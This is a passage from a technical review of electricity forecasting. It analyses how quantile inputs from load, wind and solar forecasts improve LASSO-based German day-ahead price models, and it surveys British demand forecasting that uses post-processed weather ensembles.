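| Best Expert variant against Expert without quantiles | 26.86 to 23.52 | 13.3% | 12.4% |
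| Best HLM variant against HLM without quantiles | 24.17 to 22.75 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Best HLM variant against Expert without quantiles | 26.86 to 22.75 | 16.6% | 15.3% |

All other percentages in this section are ordinary reductions. The 15.3% combines the effects of moving from Expert to HLM and adding quantiles. The move to HLM alone cuts RMSE by 10.0%.

### Statistical significance

Uniejewski and Ziel compare pairs of models with a test by the econometricians Giacomini and White. For each day *d*, they calculate the difference Δ between the two models' RMSEs over the 24 hours, then fit

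Δ(*d*) = φ₀ + φ₁ × Δ(*d* − 1) + error

If the models are equally good and yesterday's difference does not help predict today's, both φ₀ and φ₁ are zero. The test measures how unlikely the observed differences would be in that case.

The significance test covers HLM without quantiles and the seven HLM variants with 201 QR quantiles per series. The variant with residual load significantly outperforms all the others. The model without quantiles is significantly worse than six of the seven variants and never significantly better. The exception is probably the variant with solar alone, which lowers RMSE by only 0.02.

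The test compares daily RMSEs without squaring them again, so a day with errors ten times as large counts ten times as much. In the RMSE for the whole period, it would count a hundred times as much. A few extreme days are therefore less likely to have produced the result.

All 49 Expert variants with QR quantiles, from the smallest grid to the largest, have a lower RMSE than Expert without them. Luck cannot easily explain this pattern, although it may account for part of the best variant's lead, since that variant is the best of 392.

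### Which series mattered

The next table shows the errors in EUR/MWh after adding 201 QR quantiles of each listed series.

| Series | Expert RMSE | Expert MAE | HLM MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 26.73 | 14.58 | 13.12 |
| Load | 26.12 | 14.28 | 12.99 |
| Wind | 25.39 | 13.99 | 12.92 |
| Total renewables | 24.63 | 13.68 | 12.79 |
| Residual load | 23.92 | 13.05 | 12.45 |
| Load and total renewables | 23.52 | 13.02 | 12.55 |
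| Load, solar and wind | 23.75 | 13.09 | 12.64 |

Wind quantiles reduce the RMSE of Expert by 5.5%, load quantiles by 2.8% and solar quantiles by 0.5%. Quantiles of total renewable generation reduce it by 8.3%, more than the sum of the wind and solar gains. Unlike separate quantiles, quantiles of the total reflect how wind and solar errors combine.

Residual load works best for HLM by both RMSE and MAE. It adds only 201 variables, while load, solar and wind together add 603 and give a worse result. This fits the economic argument that the price depends on how much the other power stations must supply, not on load, wind or solar separately. For Expert, load and total renewables work best as two separate sets, but their advantage over residual load almost disappears by MAE.

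With these two sets, Expert has an RMSE of 23.52, lower than the 24.17 of HLM without quantiles. Better information about three inputs for a single hour thus made up for not having the other hours' forecasts and prices.

### How many quantiles are enough

For Expert with load and total renewables, RMSE depends on the number of levels per series as follows:

| Levels per series | HS | ReLU control | QR |
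|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.64 | 26.62 | 25.23 |
| 7 | 26.63 | 26.62 | 25.06 |
| 11 | 26.64 | 26.54 | 24.85 |
| 21 | 26.60 | 26.25 | 24.31 |
| 51 | 26.57 | 25.78 | 23.88 |
| 101 | 26.55 | 25.52 | 23.74 |
| 201 | 26.55 | 25.32 | 23.52 |

Adding five QR quantiles per series (ten extra variables) reduces RMSE by 6.1%, almost half of the 12.4% reduction with 201 quantiles. With 21 quantiles, the reduction is about three quarters of the maximum.

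Five QR quantiles per series also slightly outperform 201 bends per series, which is the clearest evidence that QR quantiles do more than help fit a curve. Five control variables provide few useful bends. One bend lies near the lowest forecast of the past year, so its variable almost always equals the point forecast, and another lies near the highest, so its variable is almost always constant.

Uniejewski and Ziel conclude that more complete information about the distribution gives a better price forecast. The results for Expert support this only partly. Going from 5 to 201 levels improves the control by 1.30, not much less than the 1.71 for QR, even though the control contains no distribution of errors. Some of the benefit of a dense grid may therefore come from having more variables to choose from. The results for HLM support the conclusion more strongly. When load and total renewables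 are the added series, its MAE falls from 12.79 to 12.55 with more QR quantiles, but only from 13.05 to 13.03 with more bends.

### Hours of the day and the quantiles LASSO kept

In HLM, QR quantiles reduced RMSE only a little between 1 and 6 a.m., but by nearly 10% around midday and in the last hours of the evening. The three best variants, which use residual load, load with renewables, and load with solar and wind, all follow this pattern.

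The difference probably arises because the most recent price available to the models is from the last hour of the previous day, which predicts the next hour's price well but the price at 10 pm poorly. Past prices contribute most to the HLM forecasts early in the day, and later hours depend more on other variables. Ben Amor and Ziel found a similar pattern in a different model of German prices, where the last known price has the most weight in the early hours and less towards the evening.

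LASSO kept quantiles more often at the hours when they improved the forecast more. In the HLM variant with load and total renewables, it often kept them in the afternoon and evening and very rarely in the morning. It also kept the extreme quantiles much more often than those near the centre.

Adding central quantiles brings little because they usually lie close to the point forecast, which HLM already contains. Their small contribution therefore doesn't mean that prices respond mainly to extreme outcomes. Neighbouring quantiles are also so similar that LASSO may choose between them almost arbitrarily. Uniejewski and Ziel found that the lower tail, the centre and the upper tail of the distribution all affected the price forecast, and that their relative importance changed during the day.

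The price model relies most often on the outermost quantiles, which are the hardest inputs to estimate because they depend on very few past days.

### What the method costs

The first price forecast needs 364 days of data to estimate quantiles, then 728 days of quantiles to estimate the price model, for a total of almost three years of archived forecasts and outcomes. A new market, or one that recently changed its rules, may not have such a record.

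The daily computing work depends on the number of series:

| Added to HLM, with 201 QR levels | Variables per hour | Quantile regressions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Residual load | 406 | 4,824 |
| Load and total renewables | 607 | 9,648 |
| Load, solar and wind | 808 | 14,472 |

Cross-validation over 100 penalties and seven groups requires 700 trial fits for each hour, or 16,800 for each day. Standard LASSO software reduces this work by using the solution for one penalty as the starting point for the next. With 392 variants and 52,680 hours, Uniejewski and Ziel estimated more than 20 million price models, far more than a forecaster would need.

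Adding quantiles of residual load gives the best result for HLM and also adds the fewest variables. Someone who now uses a model like Expert could also just switch to HLM, which reduces RMSE by 10.0% without any quantiles. Keeping Expert and adding 201 quantiles each of load and renewables reduces it by 12.4%, while switching to HLM and adding quantiles of residual load reduces it by 15.3%.

### One market and an energy crisis

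The experiment covers a single market, which changed during the test. Until the end of September 2018, Germany shared its electricity price with Austria as well as Luxembourg, whereas the load, wind and solar data cover Germany alone. The 728-day estimation windows contained some of these older prices until September 2020.

The test period also includes the energy crisis of 2021–22, when gas prices pushed electricity prices to record levels. Ben Amor and Ziel, whose test period begins in January 2022, report prices from −500 to more than 930 EUR/MWh. The standard deviation was 115 EUR/MWh, compared with 53 in the earlier years they used to set up their models.

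Such years can dominate an RMSE. Suppose a model had an RMSE of 10 in four ordinary years and 40 in two crisis years. Its RMSE over all six would be 24.5, close to that of HLM, and the crisis years would account for 89% of the squared error. The main results pool all six years, so the 5.9% reduction may come mostly from the crisis years. The 5.2% reduction in MAE is somewhat reassuring because MAE gives extreme hours less weight, but in the same example the crisis years would still account for about two thirds of the absolute error.

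The supply-curve argument treats the price as a function of actual residual load, but traders have only the forecasts available at noon when they bid. Uncertainty can still affect the price if traders take it into account, but the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

Uniejewski and Ziel also argue that the load, wind and solar forecasts now published are insufficient, because users need dense sets of quantiles. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they made all the quantiles themselves from public point forecasts and outcomes, as other forecasters can. Quantiles from the grid operators could contain extra information, such as how much the weather scenarios disagree about a particular day, but the experiment did not include any.

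### Later work

Uniejewski and Ziel (2026) published the study in the journal *Renewable Energy* under a new title beginning *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in another market yet.

Both price models in the experiment are linear, and other research suggests that this matters. Ben Amor and Ziel forecast German prices by adding the outputs of three jointly trained components. One is a linear model similar to Expert. The other two are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one day to the next, and one of them can represent non-linear relationships. All three components receive only point forecasts of load, wind and solar. Between January 2022 and January 2025, the combined model's RMSE was about 11% lower than that of the best competing model. The competitors included large linear models and neural networks.

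That is a bigger improvement than QR quantiles brought to HLM, although the two studies use different test periods and competitors. A more flexible model can evidently extract more from point forecasts than HLM does. It might already capture part of what the quantiles add to a linear model, or it might use the quantiles better than a linear model does. Testing this would require comparing the network's errors with and without the quantiles as inputs.

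In *A probabilistic merit order for electricity price forecasting*, Ghelasi, Browell and Ziel (2025) instead average over scenarios. They forecast distributions for load, wind, solar, fuel prices and the availability of power stations. They draw random combinations from these distributions, taking account of how load, wind and solar errors move together, and run each combination through a model of the German supply curve. They adjust the curve's parameters, such as the efficiency of power stations, to minimise the CRPS of the resulting price forecasts.

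| Model | RMSE | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 41.47 | 25.98 | 20.46 |
| Statistical benchmark | 29.19 | 18.21 | 14.04 |
| Supply-curve model with input distributions | 25.81 | 17.28 | 13.92 |

The supply-curve model's RMSE is 11.6% lower than the statistical benchmark's, but its CRPS is less than 1% lower. It therefore mainly improves the point forecast, even though its parameters minimise a score for the whole distribution. The comparison does not isolate the effect of input uncertainty, because the benchmark is a different kind of model. Measuring that effect would require running the same supply curve with a single number for each input.

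The research project that funded the quantile experiment, Wrocław University of Science and Technology's *Probabilistic predictions as inputs to statistical learning models*, runs until the end of January 2027. Its project page lists two further tasks. They are to forecast the full distribution of prices using quantile inputs, and to measure the value of such forecasts to people who make decisions in electricity markets, which RMSE and MAE do not measure.

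## Why quantile regression helped where historical simulation did not

The most accurate quantiles gave the best price forecasts, but the size of the gain is hard to explain. For residual load, the CRPS of QR is only about 1% lower than that of HS, yet QR quantiles cut the RMSE of the Expert price model by 10.9%, compared with 0.9% for HS quantiles. The CRPS of CP is 14% higher than that of HS, but CP quantiles gave price forecasts as accurate as those from HS quantiles.

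Uniejewski and Ziel conclude that the quality of the quantile forecasts strongly affects the price forecast. In their account, QR does best because it is the most accurate of the three methods and because its intervals widen as the forecast level rises. The best evidence for this view is that QR has the lowest CRPS for every series and, with 201 levels, gives a lower price RMSE than HS or CP for all seven sets of series in both price models.

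But where QR improved the quantiles most, it did not improve the price forecasts most:

| Series | Reduction in CRPS, QR against HS | Reduction in Expert RMSE, QR against HS |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Load | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Solar | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Total renewables | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| Residual load | 1.1% | 10.2% |

Residual load has the smallest gain in CRPS but the largest gain in price accuracy. Part of the reason may be that the price depends more on residual load than on wind or solar alone. That doesn't explain why CP's much worse quantiles did not reduce price accuracy.

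### Quantiles that a linear model can already build

The published formulas suggest a different explanation, though Uniejewski and Ziel did not report it as a finding and their experiment did not test it.

Let *x̂* be the residual load forecast for one hour of day *d*. The HS quantile at level τ is

*q*(τ, *d*) = *x̂* + *c*(τ, *d*)

where *c* is the τ quantile of the past year's errors. If the price model gives each quantile a coefficient *b*(τ), all 201 quantiles together contribute

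Σ *b*(τ) × *q*(τ, *d*) = *x̂* × Σ *b*(τ) + Σ *b*(τ) × *c*(τ, *d*)

The first term is a multiple of *x̂*. Both price models already contain the load, wind and solar forecasts, so they can normally produce that multiple without quantiles. If the error quantiles *c* stay the same, the second term is a constant, which the model's intercept can supply. For example, if *c* is 4 GW, a price of 88 + 3*q* equals 100 + 3*x̂*.

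HS therefore adds information only when *c* changes, which happens slowly as new days replace old ones in the one-year window. Each change shifts the price forecast by the same amount at every level of residual load. Recent prices, which both models include, already reflect much of that shift.

The argument also applies to CP, whose quantiles are *x̂* plus or minus a slowly changing number, and it explains why CP's poor CRPS did not matter. CRPS penalises misplaced quantiles, but their usefulness in a regression depends on how they vary. Adding 10 GW to every HS quantile would make the CRPS much worse but leave every price forecast unchanged, because Uniejewski and Ziel standardise the inputs and do not penalise the intercept.

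A QR quantile is β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × *x̂*. If the two coefficients stay fixed, this is also a linear function of *x̂*, so it is just as redundant in a linear model that already contains *x̂*. The same is true of the interval width, even though it changes with *x̂*. In the five-day example from the section on German load, wind and solar, the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles was 0.3*x̂* − 11.

QR also gives almost identical quantiles for two days that are close together and have the same point forecast, even if weather forecasters are sure about one and very unsure about the other. The gain from QR therefore cannot come from day-to-day differences in uncertainty that the point forecast does not already reflect.

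### What HS rules out

QR quantiles could still be useful to a linear model for four reasons: negative values are replaced with zero, LASSO shrinks the coefficients differently, the QR coefficients change over time, and crossed quantiles are sorted. The first two also apply to HS, so its results indicate how much they can matter.

Replacing negative values with zero puts a bend in the relationship between the forecast and the HS quantile. In the earlier wind example, the 5% quantile stays at zero until the forecast reaches 3 GW, then rises. But HS wind quantiles reduced Expert's RMSE by only 0.5%, and residual load, which Uniejewski and Ziel did not truncate, produced the largest gain for a single series.

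LASSO shrinkage is a less obvious possibility. Adding an exact copy of an input changes nothing, because LASSO penalises coefficients of 3 and 1 as much as a single coefficient of 4. But residual load combines three inputs, the load, wind and solar forecasts. If these are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 GW, their combination has a standard deviation of 17.3 GW. LASSO penalises the coefficients of standardised inputs, so a price effect of *b* per GW incurs a penalty of 30*b* through the three separate forecasts but only 17.3*b* through a residual load quantile. LASSO therefore shrinks the effect less when the model uses the quantile. Residual load quantiles also reintroduce the solar forecast in hours when the base model omits it. HS quantiles have both advantages and reduced RMSE by 0.9% in Expert and 0.1% in HLM.

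That leaves changing coefficients and sorting as the likely sources of QR's advantage.

### Slopes that change over time

The QR lines change as the one-year window moves, and the window's data turn over completely twice during the 728 days used to train each price model. The term β₁(τ, *d*) × *x̂* is therefore not a fixed multiple of *x̂*, so it can help the price model represent a response to residual load that changes over time.

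Suppose that each extra GW of residual load raised the price by 2 EUR/MWh in the first year of the price window and by 6 in the second. A model with one fixed slope settles near 4. If residual load is then 10 GW above average, the price forecast is about 20 EUR/MWh too low. Now suppose that one QR quantile was 1.0*x̂* in the first year and 1.1*x̂* in the second. The combination

−38*x̂* + 40*q*

equals 2*x̂* in the first year and 6*x̂* in the second, so the model has the right slope for tomorrow. HS quantiles cannot do this because their slope is always 1.

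The German market did change in this way. According to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons* (2024), prices averaged about 40 EUR/MWh until late 2021, rose above 800 in 2022 and have averaged slightly below 100 since 2023. When gas becomes more expensive, the cost gap between gas-fired and cheaper power stations can widen, which makes the supply curve steeper. According to *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023), an older model built on data from 2006 to 2008 assumed that the curves relating residual load to price had a fixed shape, an assumption that is far less valid in a period that includes the gas crisis.

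Errors of this kind are large enough to account for the gain. QR quantiles of residual load lowered Expert's mean squared error from 721 to 572. If the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the correction, as they would be in a least-squares fit, the correction has a typical size of √149, or about 12 EUR/MWh. The QR and HS quantiles have nearly the same CRPS, so their accuracy alone could hardly explain such a difference.

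The changing slopes might also reflect real changes in the input forecasts. Suppose the grid operators change their method, and each extra GW in the forecast now corresponds to 1.05 GW of actual residual load instead of 1.00. QR would fit the new slope, while HS would correct only the average level. But for a forecast 10 GW above average, the new slope adds 0.5 GW. At 6 EUR/MWh per GW, that amounts to 3 EUR/MWh, well short of 12.

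The weak point of this explanation is that QR never uses prices, so its slopes would change at the same time as the price response only by coincidence. LASSO has 201 quantiles to choose from, so it may find one whose slope happens to do this. Because that slope and the price response usually change slowly, the match may last long enough to improve the next day's forecast.

### Bends created by sorting

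Sorting can make a quantile non-linear even if the QR coefficients never change. Suppose the 90% line for wind generation is 3 + 1.05*x̂* and the 95% line is 1 + 1.2*x̂*. They cross where

3 + 1.05*x̂* = 1 + 1.2*x̂*

or at *x̂* = 2/0.15 = 13.3 GW. For a forecast of 10 GW, the lines give a 90% quantile of 13.5 and a 95% quantile of 13, in the wrong order. Sorting exchanges them. For a forecast of 20 GW, the values are 24 and 25, and sorting changes nothing.

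| Sorted quantile | Below 13.3 GW | Above 13.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 + 1.2*x̂* | 3 + 1.05*x̂* |
| 95% | 3 + 1.05*x̂* | 1 + 1.2*x̂* |

Each sorted quantile now has a bend at 13.3 GW. The 95% quantile equals

3 + 1.05*x̂* + 0.15 × max(*x̂* − 13.3, 0)

The last term is a weak version of the ReLU control. Making the price rise by an extra 5 EUR/MWh per GW above the bend takes a coefficient of 5 on the ReLU control, but 5/0.15 ≈ 33 on the sorted quantile, plus −35 on *x̂* to cancel the rest of the quantile's effect. LASSO penalises such large coefficients heavily.

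The number of useful bends depends on where the lines cross. A set of 201 lines with different slopes has 20,100 crossings, but many may be at forecast values that never occur. *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021) treats crossings outside the range of the data as acceptable and finds that quantile levels near 0 and 1 are especially prone to crossing.

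The ReLU control achieved 40% of QR's RMSE reduction in Expert and 17% in HLM, which roughly indicates how much of QR's gain bends can explain. The true share might be higher, because LASSO may have missed some useful bends. Bends alone could have produced gains of this size, but QR may have worked in some other way.

In HLM, going from 5 to 201 quantile levels of residual load lowered the RMSE from 23.61 to 22.75 EUR/MWh with QR, but only from 24.03 to 23.93 with the control, and it stayed at 24.15 with HS. Adding bends therefore helped little, while adding QR lines improved the forecast more. This also fits the explanation based on changing slopes, since each added QR line has its own history of changes for LASSO to choose from.

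### Why LASSO kept the extreme quantiles

LASSO kept the extreme quantiles of load and renewables much more often than the central ones. Uniejewski and Ziel suggest that rare but critical events, such as demand spikes, low wind and renewable surpluses, affect prices. Traders may pay attention to such risks, but an extreme QR quantile is a poor measure of the risk on a particular day because it depends only on that day's point forecast and the past year's forecast errors.

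Extreme quantiles may instead be useful because their coefficients change most. In the five-day example, the 90% line was 1.1*x̂* − 1. If the window moves on and the day with a forecast of 60 GW drops out, the line for the remaining four days is 0.9*x̂* + 7. Losing that one day lowers the 90% quantile for a forecast of 60 GW from 65 to 61 GW.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, warn that a sample quantile can be very inaccurate when its level times the number of observations is below 1. This product is about 0.5 for the lowest quantile in the German experiment. For regressions, they recommend that the product be at least 30 per coefficient before relying on the usual normal approximation. With two coefficients and 363 days, only levels between about 17% and 83% meet that standard.

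Larger changes in slope are also easier for LASSO to use because they need smaller coefficients. In the earlier example, a quantile whose slope rose from 1.0 to 1.1 needed coefficients of −38 and 40. If the slope of an extreme quantile rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the combination −6*x̂* + 10*q* would give the same two price slopes with a much lower penalty. The outermost line can also stay the same for weeks and then jump when one of the two days that determine it leaves the window. Such a jump divides the price model's training data into two periods with different slopes.

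How often LASSO keeps a variable is an unreliable guide to that variable's importance, because LASSO chooses almost arbitrarily between similar quantiles. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains that small changes in the training data can change which of several similar variables it keeps. Suppose LASSO always keeps one of 100 nearly identical central quantiles, but a different one each day. Each quantile then appears in only 1% of the models, even though every model uses the centre of the distribution. An extreme quantile with few close neighbours would appear more often even if it were no more important.

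### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would freeze the QR coefficients within each price window. For every price forecast, a researcher would apply the latest QR lines to all 728 training days and to the day being forecast. Doing this with and without sorting, and comparing the results with the usual daily re-estimation, gives four variants for residual load:

| QR coefficients | Without sorting | With sorting |
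|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing beyond the point forecast, apart from altered shrinkage | Fixed bends |
| Re-estimated daily | Changing slopes | Changing slopes and bends |

If the redundancy argument is right, quantiles that are neither re-estimated nor sorted should do about as well as historical simulation. If re-estimating the quantiles without sorting them keeps most of the 10.9% gain, the main cause is changing slopes. If sorting them without re-estimating them keeps most of the gain, the main cause is the bends that sorting creates.

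A placebo test could show whether the German forecast errors matter at all. The test would apply QR coefficients estimated from another country's load, wind and solar records to the German residual load forecasts. The resulting quantiles would not reliably measure German uncertainty, but their slopes would still change over time. A similar gain in accuracy would mean that the price model mainly uses those changes. Adding only the QR median would test whether the quantiles help by correcting the point forecast. If the median alone achieves most of the gain, the rest of the distribution adds little.

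Adding the product of residual load and the gas price to the model would also test the changing price response directly. If QR quantiles then bring little further improvement, they probably helped by approximating that product. A shorter price window is another option, since *Statistical electricity price forecasting* finds that models trained on short periods adapt faster to structural changes, though they capture general relationships less well. Calculating errors separately for each year would also show when QR had an advantage. An advantage mainly from 2021 onwards would suggest that the crisis was the cause, while a steady advantage from 2018 would be harder to attribute to a changing supply curve.

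Uniejewski and Ziel chose linear models to isolate the effect of the quantile inputs, and they expect that non-linear models could benefit even more. The redundancy argument gives reason to doubt this for QR quantiles, because a flexible model can fit non-linear effects itself and, if it also receives fuel prices, can learn when the supply curve becomes steeper. A basic version of the test could use the benchmark in *Understanding electricity prices beyond the merit order principle using explainable AI* (2022), which fits a cubic curve to German prices and residual load. A more demanding version could use the supply-curve model from Ghelasi and Ziel's *A data-driven merit order* (2025), which is estimated from past prices and includes fuel costs, plant efficiencies and available capacity. That model outperformed leading machine learning models on German data.

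With a supply curve, the researcher could calculate the price at each of the 201 quantiles of residual load and average those prices. HS quantiles would no longer be redundant, because their spread would affect the average wherever the curve bends. The position of the quantiles would also matter, so CP should do worse than HS if the curve describes how prices respond to actual residual load. Equal results for CP and HS would be evidence against the redundancy argument.

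None of these tests would show how much the point forecast gains from information about a particular day's uncertainty. Testing that requires an input such as the spread of a weather ensemble.

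## British electricity demand: averaging forecasts over weather scenarios

Unlike the German quantiles, a weather ensemble can distinguish two days that have the same point forecast, because its members stay close together when the weather is easy to predict and spread apart when it is not. Electricity demand was one of the first quantities that researchers forecast using weather ensembles.

In *Neural network load forecasting with weather ensemble predictions* (2002), Taylor and Buizza used a neural network to forecast demand in England and Wales one to ten days ahead. A neural network learns the shape of the relationship between weather and demand from data instead of following a formula chosen in advance. They also used a regression model in *Using weather ensemble predictions in electricity demand forecasting*, which appeared in 2000 as a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range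 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces the ensembles, and in 2003 as a journal article.

### One demand forecast per weather scenario

The procedure is the same for both models:

1. Fit a model that predicts demand from the weather and the calendar.
2. Take the 51 members of the latest ensemble. Each gives a complete scenario for temperature, wind speed and cloud cover over the next ten days.
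3. Run the demand model once for each member, which gives 51 demand forecasts for each day.
4. Use the average of the 51 as the point forecast, and their spread to estimate its uncertainty.

Within each scenario, all the weather inputs must come from the same ensemble member, so member 17's temperature is used with member 17's wind speed. The same member must also supply the weather for every day, because people respond slowly to a change in temperature. British forecasters account for this delay with an *effective temperature*, which is half the recent temperature plus half the previous effective temperature. A cold Monday still lowers Wednesday's effective temperature, so Wednesday's demand depends on the member's temperatures earlier in the week as well as on the day itself.

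In both studies, the average of the demand scenarios was more accurate than a demand forecast based on a traditional single weather forecast. The abstracts do not give the size of the difference.

### Two reasons why the average can win

One possible reason is the plug-in error. British demand models include a variable called the *cooling power of wind*, because wind makes people use more heating when it is already cool outside:

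cooling power = √(wind speed) × (18.3 − temperature)

This applies below 18.3°C. Above that, cooling power is zero, so its graph against temperature has a corner like the one in the simplified supply curve. Suppose the wind speed is 4 metres per second (m/s) and the temperature forecast is exactly 18.3°C, so the plug-in value is zero. If the temperature is equally likely to be 16.3°C or 20.3°C, cooling power is either 4 or 0, and its average is 2.

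The other reason is that the average of an ensemble is usually a better weather forecast than any single run. This applies even to a linear demand model, for which averaging the 51 demand forecasts is the same as forecasting demand from the average weather.

Suppose the predictable part of the temperature is *m*, and that the actual temperature and every member deviate from *m* independently with variance *s*². The expected squared errors are:

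- for one member: *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*²
- for the average of 51 members: *s*² + *s*²/51 ≈ 1.02*s*²

Averaging removes nearly all the random deviation in the forecast, and RMSE falls by about 29%. This is close to a best case. A traditional forecast starts from the best estimate of the current weather, so it is more accurate than a typical ensemble member for the first day or two. After a week or more, small errors in the starting conditions have grown enough that the traditional forecast behaves almost like another member. The advantage of averaging should therefore grow with the lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

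If the average of the 51 demand forecasts beats a forecast made from a traditional weather run, the gain may come from a better weather forecast rather than from using the distribution. Running the demand model once on the ensemble average separates the two effects, because it gives a plug-in forecast that uses the better weather forecast but not the distribution. The difference in accuracy between the traditional forecast and this plug-in forecast measures the benefit of better weather forecasting, and the difference between the plug-in forecast and the average of the 51 demand forecasts measures the benefit of using the distribution.

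### How the energy sector took up ensembles

According to Finney's *How ensemble forecasts enhance the energy sector*, energy companies in the early 2000s concentrated on single weather runs. They gradually adopted ensemble averages between 2000 and 2005. They were using probabilities more widely by 2010, but made increasing use of the individual ensemble members only in the following decade.

Altalo and Smith (2004), in *Using ensemble weather forecasts to manage utilities risk*, describe a demonstration project for the operator of California's transmission grid. They attribute between 40% and 90% of demand forecast error to weather forecasts, and write that the resulting error can reach 8% to 10% of demand.

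Taylor and Buizza also extended the approach to wind power, working with the mathematician Patrick McSharry. In *Wind Power Density Forecasting Using Ensemble Predictions and Time Series Models* (Taylor, McSharry and Buizza, 2008), they forecast the output of British wind farms from ensembles and from statistical models of past output. They got their best point forecasts and distributions by calibrating and smoothing the ensemble-based distribution.

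The early demand studies used the weather scenarios as ECMWF supplied them and corrected only the resulting demand scenarios. Two decades later, *Probabilistic load forecasting using post-processed weather ensemble predictions* (Ludwig, Arora and Taylor, 2022) corrected the weather scenarios before using them to forecast demand.

### Midday demand in 2017

Ludwig and colleagues forecast midday demand in Great Britain one to six days ahead for every day of 2017. Their weather input combines forecasts for seven places, with weights from 0.28 for Heathrow to 0.07 for Leeming in Yorkshire. National Grid, which ran the transmission network, used the same places and weights but a single forecast for each weather variable.

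The demand model is a linear regression based on National Grid's model. Its inputs include the day of the week, public holidays, past demand and the weather. A second regression predicts each day's error from the errors of the previous 28 days. LASSO kept 39 of 53 candidate variables. Five of them involve the weather: temperature, temperature on weekends, wind speed, cloud cover and the cooling power of wind.

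Ludwig and colleagues fitted this model to actual weather from 2006 to 2016, so averaging over scenarios doesn't count errors in the weather forecasts twice.

They compared five versions of the weather input:

- no weather at all
- the raw ensemble
- an ensemble with corrected averages and spreads
- a corrected ensemble that also keeps the original joint pattern of the weather variables
- the actual weather, which nobody has in advance, as an estimate of the best achievable accuracy

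### Correcting the bias and the spread

The raw temperature ensemble had both of the usual faults. Its members were biased, and the actual temperature fell outside their range too often. *Ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS) corrects both by replacing the members with a smooth distribution. For temperature, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × (high-resolution run) + *a*₂ × (control run) + *a*₃ × (average of the other 50 members)

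σ² = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (variance of those 50 members)

The control run is the member that starts from the best estimate of current conditions. The high-resolution run is a separate forecast that represents the atmosphere in finer detail. EMOS estimates the coefficients from recent forecasts and the weather that followed.

Suppose that the high-resolution run gives 10°C, the control run 9°C and the other members 9.4°C on average, and that *a*₀ is 1 and the three weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The corrected mean is then 1 + 3 + 1.8 + 4.7 = 10.5°C. Suppose also that the members have a variance of 0.4, and that *b*₀ is 0.5 and *b*₁ is 1.2. The corrected variance is then 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.98, so the standard deviation rises from 0.63 to 0.99°C. The *b*₁ term makes the corrected distribution wider on days when the members disagree more.

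The forecast for wind speed is a normal distribution cut off at zero. The forecast for cloud cover, which meteorologists record in eighths of the sky, gives a probability for each of nine levels from clear to overcast. In tests on data from 2016, a training window of 30 days worked best among lengths from 10 to 100 days. A short window adapts quickly to the seasons and to changes in the weather model, but it leaves few observations for estimating the coefficients.

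### Restoring the joint pattern

EMOS corrects each variable at each lead time separately, so it loses the relationships between variables and between lead times. Drawing independently from the corrected distributions can produce temperatures and wind speeds that rarely occur together, or a temperature that jumps up and down from day to day.

*Ensemble copula coupling* (ECC) takes the missing connection from the raw ensemble. It assumes that although the raw values are biased and too close together, their order is informative. An example with four members shows how this works:

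| Member | Raw temperature (rank) | Raw wind (rank) | Corrected temperature | Corrected wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4°C (1) | 3 m/s (1) | 3°C | 4 m/s |
| B | 5°C (2) | 6 m/s (3) | 5°C | 8 m/s |
| C | 6°C (3) | 5 m/s (2) | 7°C | 6 m/s |
| D | 7°C (4) | 8 m/s (4) | 9°C | 10 m/s |

The corrected distributions give temperatures of 3, 5, 7 and 9°C and wind speeds of 4, 6, 8 and 10 m/s. Member B had the second-lowest temperature and the third-lowest wind speed, so it receives 5°C and 8 m/s. The coldest scenario is still the calmest, and the mildest is still the windiest. Doing the same at every lead time also preserves each member's path from day to day.

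Ludwig and colleagues use a variant that produces more scenarios than there are ensemble members. They divide each corrected distribution into equally probable slices, one per ensemble member, and draw several random values from the slice that matches each member's rank. With 1,000 samples in total, each member contributes about 20. They run every sample through the demand regression and use the mean of the results as the point forecast when calculating RMSE, and the median when calculating MAPE.

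### Errors from one to six days ahead

The table gives the RMSE of the midday demand forecasts. The paper labels demand in kilowatt-hours, but values of 20,000 to 50,000 for the whole country make sense only in megawatts.

| Days ahead | No weather | Raw ensemble | EMOS | EMOS with ECC | Actual weather | Reduction, EMOS with ECC against raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,699 | 2,204 | 2,172 | 1,993 | 1,806 | 9.6% |
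| 2 | 2,704 | 2,200 | 2,202 | 2,065 | 1,799 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2,769 | 2,186 | 2,179 | 1,984 | 1,770 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 2,781 | 2,163 | 2,144 | 2,021 | 1,793 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 2,777 | 2,145 | 2,161 | 2,027 | 1,779 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 2,737 | 2,149 | 2,179 | 2,098 | 1,754 | 2.4% |

Including the weather gives the largest improvement. On day one, using the raw ensemble reduces RMSE by 18% compared with the model that has no weather inputs. EMOS alone reduces it by only a further 1.4%, and does slightly worse than the raw ensemble on days two, five and six. EMOS with ECC has the lowest RMSE of the three ensemble versions on every day. On day one, it closes about half the RMSE gap between using the raw ensemble and using actual weather. Its advantage over the raw ensemble shrinks unevenly to 2.4% by day six, when their MAPEs are almost the same (5.30% and 5.32%).

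The CRPS of the whole demand distribution improves by about as much as the point forecast. EMOS with ECC lowers CRPS by 10.9% on day one and 2.3% on day six, compared with the raw ensemble. A more realistic spread was probably not the main benefit, because it should have improved CRPS considerably more than RMSE. On day one, the CRPS advantage of EMOS with ECC over each of the other ensemble versions is statistically significant, but the published test statistics don't cover RMSE.

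Ludwig and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of up to 40% over the model without weather. That figure comes from day five and divides the baseline's CRPS by the model's:

1,625.71 / 1,161.87 − 1 = 39.9%

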